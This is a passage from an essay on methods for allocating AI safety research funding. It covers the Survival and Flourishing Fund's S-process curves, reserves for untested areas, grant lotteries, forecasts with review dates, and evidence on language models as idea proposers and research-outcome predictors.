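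A recommender who admires an organisation's work may still give it a zero if it has already received $1.5 million from someone else, because another dollar may no longer seem worthwhile. We therefore can't infer from the figures what a simple vote would have funded.

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks show how much depends on whom the funder trusts. The organisers had expected each track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million.

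Curves also allow the calculation to continue beyond the available budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the organisers would recommend to donors with more to give. This is more useful than a list of rejected applicants because it shows where extra money should go first.

The method works only if the curves match what people think. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complains that several colleagues misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One had implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of the curves after the author objected. A commenter who thought he might be that recommender said the figure had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

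Applicants can also affect the curve by how much they ask for. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 1, the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000, and the fund stops giving when that value reaches 0.5. The applicant gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, the same calculation gives it $200,000, even though its best work is no better. A funder can reduce this problem by asking what each part of the money would pay for.

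### Keeping money for untested areas

An area that nobody can score has no curve, so it receives no money under the calculation. The simplest remedy is to set some money aside before the calculation. In the worked example, holding back 10% of the $15 million would reduce the value of the remaining grants by only about 7%, because the last dollars in B and C do the least good. The reserve is worthwhile if money spent on the untested areas does, on average, slightly more good than those last dollars.

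For its 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate budgets for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to support work that earlier rounds might have missed. Each had its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million, and together they made up about 30% of the planned total. The plan shows that a funder can run such a reserve, though 30% may not be the right share. In AI safety, 10% might be a reasonable start. It would fund small grants to find out whether an area deserves a place in the next scoring round.

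### Drawing lots between close proposals

Once a subfield has a budget, the funder could choose proposals by partial lottery, accepting the clearly strong ones, rejecting the clearly weak ones and drawing lots among the rest. In a contest such as UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funded 60 proposals, those ranked 60th and 61st are probably too close for anyone to say which is better.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) estimated the size of that middle group in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. They repeatedly resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder to see how the results might have differed. About 9% of the applications were always funded, 61% never were, and 29% sometimes were. Chance already decides many grants, and a lottery at least makes this explicit.

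New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported a lottery for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how they prepared their applications, so it apparently saved them little work. Only about 39% of those invited replied, and past winners were more favourable than losers.

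There is much less evidence on whether lotteries fund better research. Their main advantage may be that they create a fair experiment. Winners and losers are alike on average, so a later difference between them shows what the grants achieved, which is very close to the marginal value that a funder wants to know. With 20 winners and 20 losers, a funder could reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so several funders would need to pool their results.

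Lotteries make less sense for choosing between whole subfields. If two subfields look equally good, the funder can split the money between them, which by the formula above usually does more good than giving it all to one.

### Forecasts and a fixed review date

Wu and Dworkin (2023) argue in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* that common ways of evaluating proposals leave unstated how much a funder values each possible result. They want reviewers to make that judgement explicit and to forecast the results. For instance, a rater who gives a high score to monitoring AI agents might forecast a 40% chance that at least two large AI companies will adopt a new monitoring method by the end of 2027.

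Such forecasts give a funder something to check results against. Without them, almost any result can look like progress once the money is spent. Announcing a review date in advance also makes it harder to keep renewing a disappointing programme just because its staff are likeable or keep promising results soon. The funder could also name a few events that would bring the review forward, such as a serious theft of model weights.

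The review can identify raters who are badly overconfident, but it would take many rounds of scores to tell a good rater from a very good one. If a perfectly calibrated rater gives a 70% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, chance alone could easily make 12 or 16 of them happen instead of the expected 14. Forecasts about adoption also don't estimate how much harm an adopted method will prevent.

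### Would a good grantmaker do better?

Some people think an elaborate process is worse than hiring someone with good judgement. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts the S-process with the ordinary approach of choosing a foundation, giving it broad instructions and leaving the details to its staff. A permanent grantmaker can do things that a temporary panel mostly can't, such as remembering what an organisation promised last year, reshaping a weak plan, keeping sensitive information private and agreeing with other funders who will pay for what.

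*SFF is very suboptimal* gives a participant's account of many of these weaknesses. No one is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and most recommenders have never done the job before. The author guesses that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system would achieve with the same money. A loss approaching half would be large, but this is one person's guess, and it compares the S-process with an imagined system rather than a real foundation.

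Nobody seems to have directly tested panels against individual grantmakers in AI safety. Even if the best grantmaker beats every panel, a donor has to know who that person is. A grantmaker who knows one subfield very well may also have little basis for comparing it with ten others. A sensible division of labour is for the panel to suggest how much each subfield should get and for grantmakers to choose the grants within it. Grantmakers should also be able to depart from the panel's figures if they write down why. The funder could then compare the results of those departures with the panel's forecasts.

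### Saving unusual bets

The S-process gives divisive ideas a better chance than averaging, which tends to eliminate them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that it generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its results don't represent the group's average opinion.

Funding a project whenever one evaluator is enthusiastic about it protects good ideas that most people misjudge, but it also protects bad ones. Suppose twelve people estimate the value of a worthless project, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high, so this system will regularly fund bad projects. The danger is greater if a project could do harm, since eleven people who see the problem can't stop the twelfth from funding it.

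The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publicly disendorse a grant. In 2024, the Freedom Track recommended a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, and two recommenders disendorsed it. A funder could go further by requiring a grant's supporters to answer the main objections in writing, and by asking an independent reviewer to look at anything that several people think is dangerous.

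Failure in ordinary research usually wastes only the money, so it makes sense to give a few people with different views their own budgets and let the rest of the money follow the average. In 2025, the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed about 10% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total, so the fund relied much more on individual enthusiasm than on the average. A funder choosing between subfields probably wants a larger share to follow the average, because mistakes at that level involve more money.

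### Can raters game the scores?

Raters who want money for their own field can exaggerate its value, but a single exaggerated answer hardly moves the median curve.

The S-process creates a different temptation. Suppose two recommenders each control $1 million and both want to fund the same $1 million project. If one pretends not to care about it, the other will pay for all of it, and the first can spend the full $1 million on something else. If both pretend, the project gets nothing. The blogger thezvi (2026), who has been a recommender four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent but says they can't do it without being obvious. That may hold for a dozen people who know one another and meet several times, but a norm against gaming would be harder to enforce among 80 anonymous raters.

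Payment can also create bad incentives. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-process, pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct, whether or not the grants work. This encourages evaluators to win donors' trust, but also to recommend spending when it would be better to wait. A flat fee, with a small bonus for accurate forecasts, would suit a panel better. The funder should know who gave each score, even if the public doesn't, so it can spot people who always favour their employers or friends.

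### Is the result out of date before it appears?

The MIT-led team collected its first ratings in September 2025 and published in June 2026. AI changed a great deal in those nine months. An S-process round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Recommenders had about 200 applications to look through in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. The work was supposed to take 30 hours, but thezvi sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time.

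Funders can make urgent grants while the slower process continues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives selected people a budget for "speculation grants", most of which reach the applicant within a month of approval. In a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the fund's organisers said these people had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Lightcone Commons aims for a round every three months, and had decided its first grants by mid-November 2026, about twelve weeks after applications closed. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas, which saves them a lot of reading but could mean that nobody reads unfamiliar work.

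A panel choosing between subfields could keep its scores from year to year and update only those that new evidence affects. If researchers find a serious flaw in a popular monitoring method, 20 people could, within a week, rescore the five areas that depend on it. After a large new grant, the funder only has to change k and rerun the calculation.

Experts will answer questions repeatedly if the process is well organised. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 and puts new questions to more than 300 experts each month. The panel forecasts AI's progress and effects, but a funder could set up a similar one to rank research priorities. Changes in the panel's answers would be easier to interpret than differences between two separate surveys, since many of the same people would answer each time. However, panellists may get tired or drop out, and regular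 contact could make them think more alike.

### Language models as proposers and scorers

Language models could speed up almost every step. Rudan writes in his 2025 history that the CHNRI method can now use AI throughout, from suggesting research ideas to scoring them. A model can read thousands of papers, merge duplicate suggestions and rescore a whole list overnight.

AI models have proposed research ideas that look better than they turn out to be. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas about language models, some from experts and others from an AI model, to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the work. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas on paper. After seeing the finished projects, they lowered their scores for the AI's ideas much more than for the experts' ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. A funder can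 still use models to look for missing areas, since a bad suggestion does little harm at that stage, but it should distrust a high score that depends on how exciting an idea sounds.

As scorers, models already beat experts at some narrow tasks in 2025. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on standard tests. These were the results:

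| Who predicted | Test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specially trained model | All pairs | 23% |
| Specially trained model | Pairs about language processing | 36% |
| Human experts | Pairs about language processing | 51% |
| Ordinary leading models of the time | All pairs | About half |

The experts did no better than a coin toss, which should worry anyone who relies on expert scores for tractability. But the model needed special training on past results, and its error rate rose to about 36% on new, unpublished ideas. The task was also much narrower than choosing between subfields. A model can learn from thousands of past experiments which technique will raise a test score, but it can't learn which research prevents AI catastrophes in the same way, because none have happened yet.

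Current models probably make fewer errors than these rates suggest. In 2026, one commenter on Chen's questions assumed that AI systems were already better than any human at forecasting. A funder should test the latest models on its own questions instead of relying on results from 2025.

Asking several models helps less than it might seem to, because they often make the same mistakes. If three models each make the wrong choice 23% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 13% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models have learned from much of the same text, so they may all overrate whatever researchers write about most. The companies that make the models also have an interest in the answer,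 so a funder should be careful about letting those models decide how much money goes to regulating AI companies.

Some funders are already trying AI models on real funding applications. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a tournament in which models compared pairs of proposals more than 1,000 times and explained why one was stronger. The team also ran the system on past applications, but acknowledges that there is no objectively right shortlist to compare the results with. Agreement with earlier human decisions is a limited test, because a model can score well by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

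For now, the safest way to use models is to have them score the list separately and to hide their scores until the human raters have submitted theirs. The funder can then investigate the areas where the two disagree most. If the models also forecast the same questions as the human raters, the funder can use the review to decide whether to give the models more weight next time.
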